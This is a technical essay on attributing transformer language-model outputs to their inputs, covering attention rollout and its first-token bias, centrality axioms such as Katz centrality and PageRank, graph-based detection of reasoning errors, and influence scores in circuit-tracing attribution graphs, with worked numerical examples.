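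The mask may also help explain attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Wu and colleagues note that sinks tend to form on tokens that every position can read, directly or through other positions, such as the first token of a prompt. A sink on the first token adds still more weight to the first column of $A$. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) shows rollout maps for six language models, three of them causal. The scores were concentrated on a few unimportant tokens, and the maps of different sentences were hard to tell apart.

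In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) tested whether real models depend on the first token as heavily as rollout suggests, using ten causal models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured influence mainly by the size of the gradient at each position, averaged over many prompts, and checked this measure by blanking out tokens. Influence was typically high at both ends of the prompt and lower in the middle.

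They then calculated the average distance the rollout scores would have to move to match this profile, as a fraction of the prompt's length. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the distance was 0.60 for rollout and 0.62 for a version without the residual stream. For comparison, a method that gave the first token all the credit would be 0.5 away from a perfectly even profile.

Rollout also did badly in two attribution tests on causal models. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, put an irrelevant story before a science passage that contained the answer to a question. A bias toward the start of such a prompt lowers a method's score, and rollout came last of ten methods on all four models. The scores warrant caution because the paper reports values of up to 5.10 for its own method, although each score is a difference between two parts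 of a total of 1 and so shouldn't exceed 1.

The same paper's perturbation tests gave mixed results. On one measure, for a dataset of biographies, rollout came second in two models and last in another. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes correcting such tests so that every method keeps the same expected amount of information from the prompt. Without this correction, two methods can get different results simply because their scores remove different amounts of information.

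In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) removed sentences one at a time from 3,270 prompts with yes-or-no questions and measured how each removal changed the log-odds of the answer, which is the difference between the two answers' logits. Among five open models, one model's rollout scores typically explained 86 percent of the variance in another model's rollout scores, but only 0.3 percent of the variance in that other model's removal effects.

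Comparing across models lowers such a figure, but this can't account for most of the gap, because one open model's removal effects typically explained 40 percent of the variance in another's. The high agreement between rollout scores is weak evidence for them, because scores that depend mainly on position would also agree.

### Better numbers on the edges

Some repairs keep the path sum and change only the edge weights. The simplest replaces the fixed half with a share $\lambda$ for attention, so each layer's matrix becomes $(1-\lambda)I + \lambda W$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the scores in the three-token example after twelve layers are about 0.36, 0.21 and 0.44. The third token now has the highest score instead of the lowest, although the attention weights are the same.

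Herasimchyk and colleagues measure $\lambda$ separately for each layer. Let $X_{t-1}$ be the vectors in the residual stream before the attention part of layer $t$, $U_t$ what attention adds, and $X_t$ their sum. Then

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lVert X_t\rVert + \lVert U_t\rVert - \lVert X_{t-1}\rVert}{2\,\lVert X_t\rVert}$$

where the double bars mean the size of the vectors. This is attention's Shapley value in a game with two players, the old vectors and the update, divided by the size of the result. It takes account of updates that partly cancel what was already there.

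With measured values of $\lambda_t$, the average distance from the influence profile fell from 0.60 to 0.09. Nothing else in the calculation changed, so the improvement came from the mixing weights. However, smaller weights only delay the concentration of influence on the first token. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that, under conditions like those of Wu and colleagues, the first token still receives all the influence in an infinitely deep model unless the sum of all the $\lambda_t$ is finite.

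The repaired profiles don't explain a particular answer, because they describe averages over many prompts, and for half of the models Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the effect of the text from the attention weights. An auditor could still use a profile as a control, to check whether a token scores higher than its position alone would predict.

A second repair accounts for what each head copies. As Pramanik and colleagues explain, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed in 2020 to multiply each attention weight by the length of the copied vector. Suppose a position gives a weight of 0.9 to an attention sink whose copied vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to "key", whose vector has length 5. The products are 0.09 and 0.5, so the share of "key" rises from 10 to 85 percent. Fuller versions also treat the residual vector as a contribution and include the effect of normalization. Kervadec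 and colleagues use the same idea for the shares on their edges.

Length still says nothing about direction. Chlenski and colleagues write the effect of a change on the log-odds as

$$\Delta \ell = \lVert \Delta z\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert \cos(\Delta z, v)$$

where $\Delta z$ is the change in the final vector after normalization and $v$ is the difference between the two answers' columns in the unembedding matrix. A large change at right angles to $v$ has no effect, and one that points the opposite way lowers the log-odds. An edge weight based on length treats all of these alike.

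Gradients bring the output into the calculation. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) describes a common method that weights each attention map by the positive gradient of the chosen output and then performs a rollout. The reason for multiplying the two appears in Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*. For the attention weights $a_{ij}$ of one head, a linear approximation gives the logit $f$ as

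$$f \approx \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{ij}}$$

A head that attends to "cabinets" but copies nothing relevant has a gradient near zero, so it gets little credit. The scores for "is" and "are" can now differ. But the method sets negative gradients to zero, which discards evidence against the output.

Two of Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's methods use the same flow calculation with different edge weights, so comparing them isolates the benefit of this change. Multiplying attention by its gradient improved the score on all five datasets, by 0.03 to 0.19. Eggen and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT models, where scores from attention alone were notably weak. The product of attention and gradient, read from the CLS token, performed about as well as SHAP, a widely used approximation to Shapley values. SHAP has to run the model many times, while the product needs only one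 forward and one backward pass.

Eggen and colleagues average the products over layers instead of multiplying the layers together, so their method's success is not evidence for rollout itself. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025), gradient-weighted rollout did worse on all four architectures than Grad-CAM, which uses gradients without rollout. The gradients may therefore contribute more than the path sum.

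### Does attention explain anything?

Researchers were already debating whether attention could serve as an explanation before rollout appeared. Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation* in 2019. According to Biccari and colleagues, this and related studies found that attention weights may correlate only weakly with other attribution scores, and that substantially different attention patterns can lead to similar predictions. Pramanik and colleagues conclude that attention shows which parts of the input a model attends to rather than what affects its output.

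Other researchers defend a more limited use of attention. Abnar and Zuidema accept that it is wrong to equate attention with explanation, but cite Wiegreffe and Pinter, among others, for the view that attention can still offer plausible and meaningful interpretations. Eggen and colleagues point to studies of BERT in which some heads consistently follow particular grammatical relations. They argue that an explanation of a transformer should use attention, its central mechanism, although they agree that attention weights alone are not faithful attributions.

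Neither finding against attention is decisive. A weak correlation with gradients counts against attention only if gradients measure influence better. Another attention pattern with the same result, like Billy's rock in the bottle example, shows that the actual pattern wasn't necessary, but not that it played no part. However, an auditor needs to know what affected the decision, and a pattern that looks plausible to a reader may have had no effect.

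Direct tests of attention and gradients give different answers for different models. *ICE* (2026) scored the faithfulness of both methods in seven language models and six languages. Gradients scored higher for LFM2 in French (73.4 percent, against 59.6 for attention), while attention scored slightly higher for Qwen in German (82.7 percent, against 80.4 for gradients). Results also depend on how the attention weights are combined. Chlenski and colleagues found almost no correlation between rollout scores and the mean or maximum of the same weights, so two auditors could both report "attention" and identify different sentences as influential.

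*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the debate as unsettled and attention as at best a partial attribution, because it records which tokens the model attended to but not why they mattered. Attention is still useful for choosing which tokens to test, but a low rollout score doesn't rule a token out. In the three-token example, the last token would score 0.01 even if the model's answer depended entirely on it.

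## Walk-counting centralities and their axioms

Rollout scores would be shares of responsibility if information moved through a transformer as the calculation assumes. Social network researchers have the same problem. Borgatti (2005), in *Centrality and Network Flow*, argued that every centrality measure, or at least its usual interpretation, assumes that traffic moves through a network in a particular way. The score is then an expected value for each node under that process. *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality* summarizes the quantities of interest as how often traffic passes through a node and how long it takes to get there. If the traffic moves differently, the formula gives what Borgatti calls the "wrong" answer.

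Borgatti classifies processes by the routes that traffic can take and by how it spreads. Traffic may be limited to shortest paths, to paths that never repeat a node, or to trails that never repeat an edge, or it may follow walks that can repeat both. It may move from one node to the next, leave copies behind one at a time, or go to all neighbours at once. A measure that counts shortest paths suits a parcel, which takes a short route and is in one place at a time. It is misleading for a rumour, which travels by roundabout routes and stays with everyone who passes it on. Borgatti concluded that the most commonly used measures don't fit most of the flows that researchers usually care about, and Zweig (2021) warns that real processes often violate the measures' assumptions.

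In a layered graph, the choice between paths, trails and walks makes no difference, but the way traffic spreads still matters a great deal.

### Copying and splitting

Was and Skibski describe four classic centrality measures using two processes. Every node $v$ starts with an amount $b(v)$. At each step, the process multiplies all amounts by a constant $a$ and moves them along the outgoing edges. In the parallel process, a node sends a copy of its whole amount along every edge, multiplied by the edge weight. In the distributed process, the node splits its amount among its edges in proportion to their weights.

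If $a$ is small enough, the amounts die away and the total that has ever been at a node is finite. This total is Katz centrality ($K$) in the parallel process and PageRank ($PR$) in the distributed one:

$$K_v = a\sum_{u} c(u,v)\,K_u + b(v), \qquad PR_v = a\sum_{u} \frac{c(u,v)}{\deg_u}\,PR_u + b(v)$$

Here $c(u,v)$ is the weight of the edge from $u$ to $v$, and $\deg_u$ is the total weight of the edges leaving $u$. The constant $a$ is the decay factor.

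The other two measures, eigenvector centrality and Katz prestige, let the process run forever without dying away and take the average amount at each node per step. Katz prestige uses the distributed process with $a = 1$ and is the same as Seeley's index. Eigenvector centrality uses the parallel process and sets $a = 1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, to cancel the growth or shrinkage that copying would cause.

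### The seven axioms

All four measures satisfy three general axioms, including Locality and Edge Deletion. Locality means that a node's score depends only on the part of the graph connected to it. Edge Deletion means that removing an edge can change the scores only of nodes reachable from the start of that edge.

The Node Combination axiom concerns merging two nodes into one, with each node's outgoing edges scaled by that node's share of their combined score. If both nodes, and all nodes reachable from them, have the same total outgoing weight, the merged node's score must be the sum of the two old scores, and no other score may change.

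Two further axioms concern changes at a single node. Edge Multiplication requires that multiplying all of the node's outgoing weights by the same positive number changes no score. Edge Compensation requires that if the node's outgoing weights are multiplied by $x$, and its incoming weights and initial amount are divided by $x$, then its own score is divided by $x$ and all other scores stay the same.

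The last two axioms fix the scores in very simple graphs. Baseline, which is unrelated to the baseline input of an attribution, sets an isolated node's score to its initial amount. Cycle sets the score of each node in a ring with equal edge weights to the average of the nodes' initial amounts.

Was and Skibski prove that each measure is the only one on its class of graphs that satisfies the three general axioms and the two in its row:

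| Measure | A node's amount | Score | Axiom for one node | Axiom for simple graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz centrality | copied | total, with decay | Edge Compensation | Baseline |
| Eigenvector centrality | copied | average per step | Edge Compensation | Cycle |
| PageRank | split | total, with decay | Edge Multiplication | Baseline |
| Katz prestige | split | average per step | Edge Multiplication | Cycle |

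### Where rollout and path sums belong

Rollout is the distributed process run backwards. Suppose we place an amount of 1 at the position where the model makes its prediction. The row of $A_L$ for that position splits this amount among the positions one layer earlier, $A_{L-1}$ splits it again, and so on. After $L$ steps, the whole amount is on the input tokens, in the proportions that rollout assigns them.

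This calculation has no decay, but adding a decay factor $a$ per edge wouldn't change the ranking. Every route from the output to a token has $L$ edges, so the factor would multiply every token's score by $a^L$. Up to that constant, rollout is PageRank on the reversed graph, with the entire initial amount at the output.

The softmax function normalizes each row of $A$ to sum to 1 before rollout begins, so copying and splitting give the same result here. The influence score used with attribution graphs also follows the distributed process, because it scales each node's inputs to sum to 1.

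A path sum without normalization is the parallel process with $a = 1$, so it is Katz centrality on the reversed graph. In a graph with cycles, $a$ has to be smaller than $1/\lambda$ or the total may be infinite. A layered graph has $\lambda = 0$ and finitely many paths, so decay is not needed to keep the total finite. Decay would also distort the result where paths differ in length. With $a = 1/2$, a direct edge of weight 2 and a two-edge path of weight 4 would both count as 1, although the path contributes twice as much to the logit.

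### Multiplying edges or compensating for them

Edge Multiplication makes sense for web pages because links are free to create, and a page shouldn't gain influence by repeating its links. Was and Skibski (2020), in *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank*, show that the axiom makes less sense in other settings. Several researchers have used PageRank to find the best tennis player in history, with an edge from the loser to the winner of each match. If we multiply all the top player's defeats by 1,000, no PageRank score changes, so that player still ranks first despite now losing most often.

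For attribution, the process runs backwards from the output, so a node's outgoing edges in the tennis example correspond to the edges *entering* a unit of the model. To see the effect, take the small graph with "key" and "cabinets" and change its one negative weight from −1 to 1. "Key" then feeds $h_1$ with weight 3 and $h_2$ with weight 1, "cabinets" feeds $h_2$ with weight 2, and the units feed the logit with weights 2 and 1. The path sums are 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 for "key" and 2 × 1 = 2 for "cabinets". Splitting an amount of 1 backwards from the logit gives 7/9 and 2/9, which are the same proportions. They agree only because $h_1$ and $h_2$ happen to receive the same total weight, and rescaling $h_2$ separates them:

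| Change to the graph | Path sums for "key" and "cabinets" | Splitting backwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 and 2 | 7/9 and 2/9 |
| Edges into $h_2$ times 10 | 16 and 20 | 7/9 and 2/9 |
| Edges into $h_2$ divided by 10, edge out of $h_2$ times 10 | 7 and 2 | 4/9 and 5/9 |

Suppose the model multiplies its values by these weights. Then the change in the second row makes "cabinets" matter more to the logit than "key", and only the path sums reflect this. The change in the third row doesn't affect what the model computes, because the factor of 10 cancels, but splitting now ranks "cabinets" first.

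Real networks allow this kind of rescaling. Many neurons use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. We can divide everything that enters such a neuron by 10 (including any constant the network adds there) and multiply everything that leaves it by 10 without changing the network's output for any input. An attribution that changes under this operation depends on an arbitrary choice of units, so Edge Compensation is the axiom an auditor should want for these graphs.

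If each edge instead holds the amount delivered, meaning the multiplier times the value of the earlier node, then splitting backwards gives the right shares and summing over paths does not. In the second row of the table, if both tokens have the value 1, then $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 30$, and they deliver 6 and 30 to the logit. Splitting backwards in these proportions gives "key" a share of 6/36 + 30/36 × 1/3 = 16/36 and "cabinets" 20/36, the same shares as the path sums of the multipliers. A path sum of the delivered amounts would give 318 for "key" and 600 for "cabinets" instead of 16 and 20, because it also multiplies each path's contribution by the value of its middle unit.

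This agreement holds whenever each node's value is the sum of what it receives. An edge's share is $c(u,v)\,x_u/x_v$, where $x_u$ and $x_v$ are the values of its two nodes. When we multiply the shares along a path, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the product of the multipliers times the token's value, divided by the logit. So Edge Multiplication is reasonable for delivered amounts, where changing a unit's scale affects only the edges that enter it.

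Attention weights fit neither case well, because they are shares of attention and not of the amount delivered.

### Do the theorems survive without cycles?

The theorems require positive edge weights. Dropping the signs in a graph with negative weights would satisfy this requirement but change what is measured. In the example, the path sum for "cabinets" would go from −2 to 2, so "cabinets" would appear to support the word that it opposes.

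The theorems for eigenvector centrality and Katz prestige also depend on cycles, which layered graphs lack. Was and Skibski first prove them for graphs in which every node has the same total outgoing weight. They replace each edge with a number of copies proportional to the traffic on it. Every node then has as many copies coming in as going out, so a single closed tour can use each copy exactly once. They lay this tour out as a ring, with a separate node for every visit. The ring meets the conditions of the Cycle axiom, so all its nodes have equal scores. They then use Node Combination to merge the visits to each original node, which recovers the original graph and its scores.

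The measures themselves also fail. Since $\lambda = 0$, the factor $1/\lambda$ in eigenvector centrality is undefined. In the process for Katz prestige, everything reaches a node without outgoing edges after finitely many steps and then disappears, so the long-run average is 0 everywhere. *Axioms for Centrality* likewise notes that Seeley's index is 0 except in groups of nodes that traffic never leaves, and that a single node without outgoing edges doesn't count as such a group.

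Katz centrality and PageRank satisfy their five axioms on layered graphs, but the axioms no longer uniquely determine them if we only consider layered graphs. This is because Node Combination applies only when all nodes reachable from the merged pair have the same total outgoing weight as the pair. In a layered graph, every path eventually ends at a node whose outgoing weight is 0, so this condition can hold only if the merged nodes have no outgoing edges either. The axiom therefore doesn't apply to merging nodes in the middle of the graph. Was and Skibski's proof handles nodes without outgoing edges by attaching an extra node with an edge to itself, which a layered graph doesn't allow.

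Many other rules then satisfy the axioms, including any rule that multiplies the contribution of each path with $k$ edges by a nonnegative number $f(k)$, where $f(0) = 1$. For example, if $f(1) = 1$ and $f(k) = 0$ for all longer paths, the rule counts direct edges and ignores all indirect influence. It still satisfies all five axioms, in a version with splitting for PageRank and a version with copying for Katz centrality.

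A stronger axiom excludes these rules. Was and Skibski point out that Katz centrality and PageRank also satisfy Node Combination without the condition on later nodes. Consider a path from $s$ through $u$ to $v$ and a separate edge from $w$ to $z$, all with weight 1. Let $s$ and $w$ start with 1 and the other nodes with 0, so that $u$ scores $f(1)$, $w$ scores 1 and $v$ scores $f(2)$. If we merge $u$ and $w$, the score of $v$ must stay the same, which requires

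$$\frac{f(1)}{1+f(1)}\,\bigl[f(1)+f(2)\bigr] = f(2)$$

The fraction is the new weight of the edge to $v$, and the bracket adds the contributions from the merged node's own starting amount and from $s$. The equation simplifies to $f(2) = f(1)^2$. Longer paths follow the same pattern, so $f(k) = a^k$ with $a = f(1)$. The remaining steps of the proof appear to work without cycles, which would restore uniqueness.

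Even then, the axioms don't determine the decay factor $a$. Setting $a = 0$, which ignores every edge, would satisfy them. An auditor who reports a path sum has to justify $a = 1$ in some other way, for example by arguing that a contribution to the logit doesn't shrink just because it passed through more layers.

Some useful guarantees hold regardless of uniqueness. If the whole initial amount is at the output, a unit with no path to the output scores 0 under both measures. Merging two tokens that form one word gives the word the sum of their scores and changes no other token's score, because input tokens have no outgoing edges in the reversed graph. Shapley values lack this property, as the example of the paragraph with two sufficient sentences showed.

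### Larger, denser and better connected

*Axioms for Centrality* tests 11 measures against three axioms that describe how a score should respond to changes in a graph. Two of them compare a clique, in which every node has an edge to every other, with a ring of nodes joined by one-way edges. Under the size axiom, if either group is large enough, its nodes should score higher than the other group's. For the density axiom, a two-way edge joins a clique and a ring of equal size, and the node at the clique's end of the edge should score higher than the node at the ring's end. Under the score-monotonicity axiom, adding an edge into a node should raise its score.

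| Measure | Size | Density | Score-monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz centrality | only when the clique grows | yes | yes |
| PageRank | no | yes | yes |
| Eigenvector centrality | only when the clique grows | yes | no |
| Seeley's index (Katz prestige) | no | yes | no |
| Harmonic centrality | yes | yes | yes |

Harmonic centrality, which adds up 1 divided by the distance from every other node, is the only one of the 11 measures that satisfies all three axioms. It would be a poor choice for a rollout graph, because it depends only on which nodes are connected and how far apart they are, and softmax makes every permitted attention weight positive. In a causal model, a token's score would therefore depend only on its position.

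The size and density axioms don't apply to a layered graph, because it can't contain a clique or a ring. Score-monotonicity does apply, and on the reversed graph it means that a unit should get more credit if it gains a connection to another unit that affects the output. The second unit must already have a positive score, since a connection to a unit with no influence can't add any.

Negative weights make this axiom undesirable. In the original example, $h_2$ lowers the logit of "is", so a stronger positive connection from "key" to $h_2$ should lower the score of "key".

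Even with positive weights, the axiom does not determine how the other tokens' scores change. Suppose "cabinets" gains an edge of weight 3 to $h_1$ in the all-positive graph. Its path sum rises from 2 to 8, while that of "key" stays at 7. If we split backwards instead, "cabinets" rises from 2/9 to 5/9 and "key" falls from 7/9 to 4/9, although none of the edges from "key" changed. A falling share can mean that a token contributes less or that another contributes more, so it helps to report the unnormalized total as well.

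### Predicting errors from the shape of a graph

Some researchers also use centralities as clues to whether an answer is wrong. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, built an attribution graph for each reasoning step that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote. They kept the most influential part of each graph, summarized it with three groups of numbers, and trained a classifier on these to recognize incorrect steps. The first group held overall statistics, such as the number of active features and the probability of the output token. The second described the features' activations and influence scores. The third described the graph's shape, including its density and two centralities, degree and betweenness (which counts shortest paths through a node).

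The table gives the chance, in percent, that the detector rates a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50. The baselines included the model's own confidence and simple classifiers that read its internal state.

| Task | Graph detector | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 75.87 | 58.81 |
| Arithmetic | 92.47 | 76.45 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 70.17 | 62.55 |

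The arithmetic result is strong, though catching 95 percent of the incorrect steps would still mean flagging 37 percent of the correct ones. The centralities contributed little to the result. Removing the whole group of features that describe the graph's shape lowered the score only from 92.47 to 90.89, while removing the activations and influence scores lowered it to 88.31.

The detector also learned different things depending on the task. After training on arithmetic alone, it scored 57.04 on GSM8K, below the best baseline. After training on GSM8K, it scored 45.77 on Boolean expressions, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together brought the arithmetic and GSM8K scores back to 90.51 and 70.62.

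Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, studied questions that a model answers using retrieved documents. They combined the features at each token into one node and compared the graphs of 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers on each of three benchmarks. The graphs of correct answers had longer paths and more connections. Their highest PageRank score was also lower, which suggests that influence was less concentrated on a single node.

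A neural network used these statistics, along with the degree and PageRank of every node, to predict whether an answer was correct. On balanced test sets of 500 answers, its accuracy was on average 11.53 percent better than the language model's accuracy in judging its own answers. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of PageRank, because the network's inputs also included the edges, their weights and the type of each token.

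Neither result shows that a node with a high centrality caused an error. A detector can rely on any pattern that tends to accompany errors across many prompts, even if the pattern is a side effect. For example, hard questions might make a model write longer answers. If each token keeps the same number of connections, a graph with twice as many tokens has about half the density. Low density would then predict errors, although changing it wouldn't prevent any. The labels mark a whole step or answer as wrong and never identify a responsible node. A centrality could even rank the nodes of every graph incorrectly and still predict errors well, if it was wrong in a consistent way.

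Both groups tested for causes by changing the model. In the early layers, Guo and colleagues strengthened attention within the question and weakened attention to the retrieved text. In later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5 to 61.6 percent on 667 questions with both relevant and irrelevant passages. This supports their account of how influence moves between the question and the documents, but it doesn't test the PageRank scores.

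Zhao and colleagues examined a model's attempt to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After adding 5 and 9, the model multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The detector flagged the step, and the researchers found an unusually high activation in a single last-layer feature that they associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the correct answer, 147.

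## Influence scores in attribution graphs

Zhao and colleagues used attribution graphs and influence scores from circuit tracing, a method that Ameisen and colleagues developed at the AI company Anthropic. Like Katz centrality and PageRank, the influence score adds up the weights of paths. But many edges in an attribution graph have negative weights, and the score discards their signs, so it can rank an input first even if removing that input has no effect on the output.

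### Building the graph

The network that replaces the MLPs in circuit tracing is a transcoder, which means that it predicts an MLP's output from its input. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

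$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets every number below a threshold to 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. Training penalizes both wrong predictions and active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active on each token. Its normalized prediction error is 21.7 percent.

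These errors add up across layers. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in a smaller research model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts, which excluded easy ones. They therefore build a substitute model for each prompt that adds the prediction errors back as constants. It also keeps the attention weights and normalization scales at their values from the original run, which makes all direct effects between features linear.

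The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely output logits. The edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the attention heads. The edges entering a feature add up to its total input, before JumpReLU applies the threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the transcoder can't explain where the errors came from.

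In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the name's last three words to the logit of "DAG", through features that promote that word's first letter in the right place. Reversing the features for one of these words in the original model weakened the features for its initial, as the graph predicted. The word "National" had very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the heads attended, which the graph doesn't include.

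### The score and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues replace each weight with its absolute value, or alternatively set negative weights to 0. They then scale the inputs of each node to sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each sending node, the total weight of all paths between any two nodes is in

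$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The second form follows because multiplying $I + A + A^2 + \cdots$ by $I - A$ leaves only $I$. A node's influence score is the entry in its column and the row of the output logit. If the graph has several logits, Ameisen and colleagues average the logits' rows, weighting each by the probability of its token. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) instead uses the row of one chosen logit, which suits an auditor who has already decided which token to explain.

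Because the inputs are scaled, influence splits as it moves back from the logit, as in PageRank. All of it ends at tokens or error nodes, because these have no inputs. The replacement score is the fraction that reaches the tokens. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average fraction of each node's input that comes from tokens and features instead of errors, with more weight on influential nodes.

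Suppose a path runs from a token through two features to the logit, and error nodes supply 20 percent of the input to each feature and to the logit. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51, because influence that reaches an error node at any step can't be traced back to the prompt.

Longer paths therefore lower the replacement score more. On one prompt, the completeness score was 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with a separate transcoder for each layer, while the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Separate transcoders tend to produce longer paths because they repeat the same feature at each layer. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides how features for Copenhagen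 and Denmark may reinforce each other in later layers.

Pruning uses the influence score to decide what an auditor sees. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep the highest until they account for about 80 percent of the total. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its scaled weight by the influence of the node it enters, and keep the edges that make up 98 percent of that total. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and leaves one edge in 500. They chose the cut-offs by hand. For another acronym prompt, changing the first cut-off had the following effect, with removed nodes counted as errors:

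| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

### Does influence predict what an ablation does?

Ameisen and colleagues tested the score on 20 prompts by ablating every feature in the original model. A feature's influence on the logit predicted the change in next-token probabilities better than the weight of its direct edge to the logit, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. They also compared one feature's influence on another with the change in the second feature when they ablated the first, and found an average rank correlation of 0.72.

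That test used absolute values, so it doesn't show whether the graph predicts the direction of an effect. It also kept the attention weights fixed. Ameisen and colleagues point out that interventions under this condition are almost certain to confirm direct effects between features, because the graph and the experiment perform nearly the same linear calculation. Indirect effects, which pass through other features, are a more meaningful test of the graph, but the 0.72 figure doesn't separate them from direct effects.

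Predictions also get worse across more layers. When the researchers made the same change in the substitute model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The effects differed considerably more in later layers, especially in size. A graph is therefore better evidence that one feature activates another nearby than that an early feature caused the output.

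In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied the score to image-generating models, with a feature instead of a logit as the target. For each of 86 targets, they ablated 30 influential features one at a time and measured the effect on the other 29. They ran the original model without freezing its attention, which makes the test stricter. The rank correlation averaged 0.68 for targets in the image-processing part of the model and 0.55 for targets in the text-processing part. It ranged from 0.32 to 0.90 across individual graphs, so a good average is weak evidence that the graph for a particular output is accurate.

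Friedman and Song test influence on an answer more directly. They edited single facts in the weights of Gemma-2-2B, for example changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, and compared the attribution graphs before and after. Features that appeared or disappeared were their candidates for carrying the new or old fact. They compared these candidates with the features that had the highest influence scores.

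For 24 edits, Friedman and Song changed the top 5 percent of their candidates together in the unedited model, then did the same with an equal number of features from the influence ranking. They used whichever strength and range of layers worked best for each set. Their own selection was better at promoting the new answer, raising its logit (relative to the average logit) by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the influence ranking. The two sets were about equally good at suppressing the original answer, with falls of 42.4 and 41.3. After Friedman and Song removed features that also changed on unrelated facts, the influence ranking did better, by 35.3 to 24.8.

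An auditor usually wants to know what supported an existing output, and for that purpose the plain influence score did as well as a method that also used the edited model for comparison. But this result applies to groups of features. A single feature rarely moved the logit much, because several features usually share a concept. Friedman and Song also cite work on toy models with known mechanisms that casts doubt on whether cross-layer transcoders represent those mechanisms faithfully.

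### When two routes cancel

A small network shows how the score can fail completely:

$$h_1 = 2x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = 2x_1 + 0.5x_3, \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

Let all three inputs be 1, with a baseline input of 0. Then $h_1 = 3$, $h_2 = 2.5$ and $y = 0.5$. The edges into $h_1$ carry 2 and 1, those into $h_2$ carry 2 and 0.5, and those into $y$ carry 3 and −2.5. After we take absolute values and scale each node's inputs, $h_1$ gets 2/3 of its input from $x_1$, $h_2$ gets 4/5 from $x_1$, and $y$ gets 6/11 from $h_1$ and 5/11 from $h_2$. The influence of $x_1$ is therefore

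$$\tfrac{6}{11}\times\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{5}{11}\times\tfrac{4}{5} = \tfrac{4}{11} + \tfrac{4}{11} = \tfrac{8}{11}$$

| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence score, absolute values | 8/11 | 2/11 | 1/11 |
| Influence score, negative edges set to 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Signed path sum | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Amount $y$ loses when the input is set to 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

Both versions of the influence score rank $x_1$ first, although it has no effect on $y$. It adds 2 to both $h_1$ and $h_2$, and these contributions cancel in the subtraction. Setting negative edges to 0 also hides the negative effect of $x_3$ on $y$. Because $x_1$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ account for 86 percent of the total influence, pruning with a cut-off of 80 percent would omit $x_2$ and $x_3$, the only inputs that affect $y$.

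The same function can be written as $y = x_2 - 0.5x_3$, and a network that computed it directly in this form would have influence scores of 0, 2/3 and 1/3. The scores therefore depend on how a network computes its output as well as on what the output is. This can be useful to someone studying the mechanism, since $x_1$ supplies most of the input to $h_1$ and $h_2$, and ablating either unit would change $y$ a great deal. But an auditor would be wrong to report that $x_1$ was 73 percent responsible for $y$, because changing $x_1$ does not change $y$.

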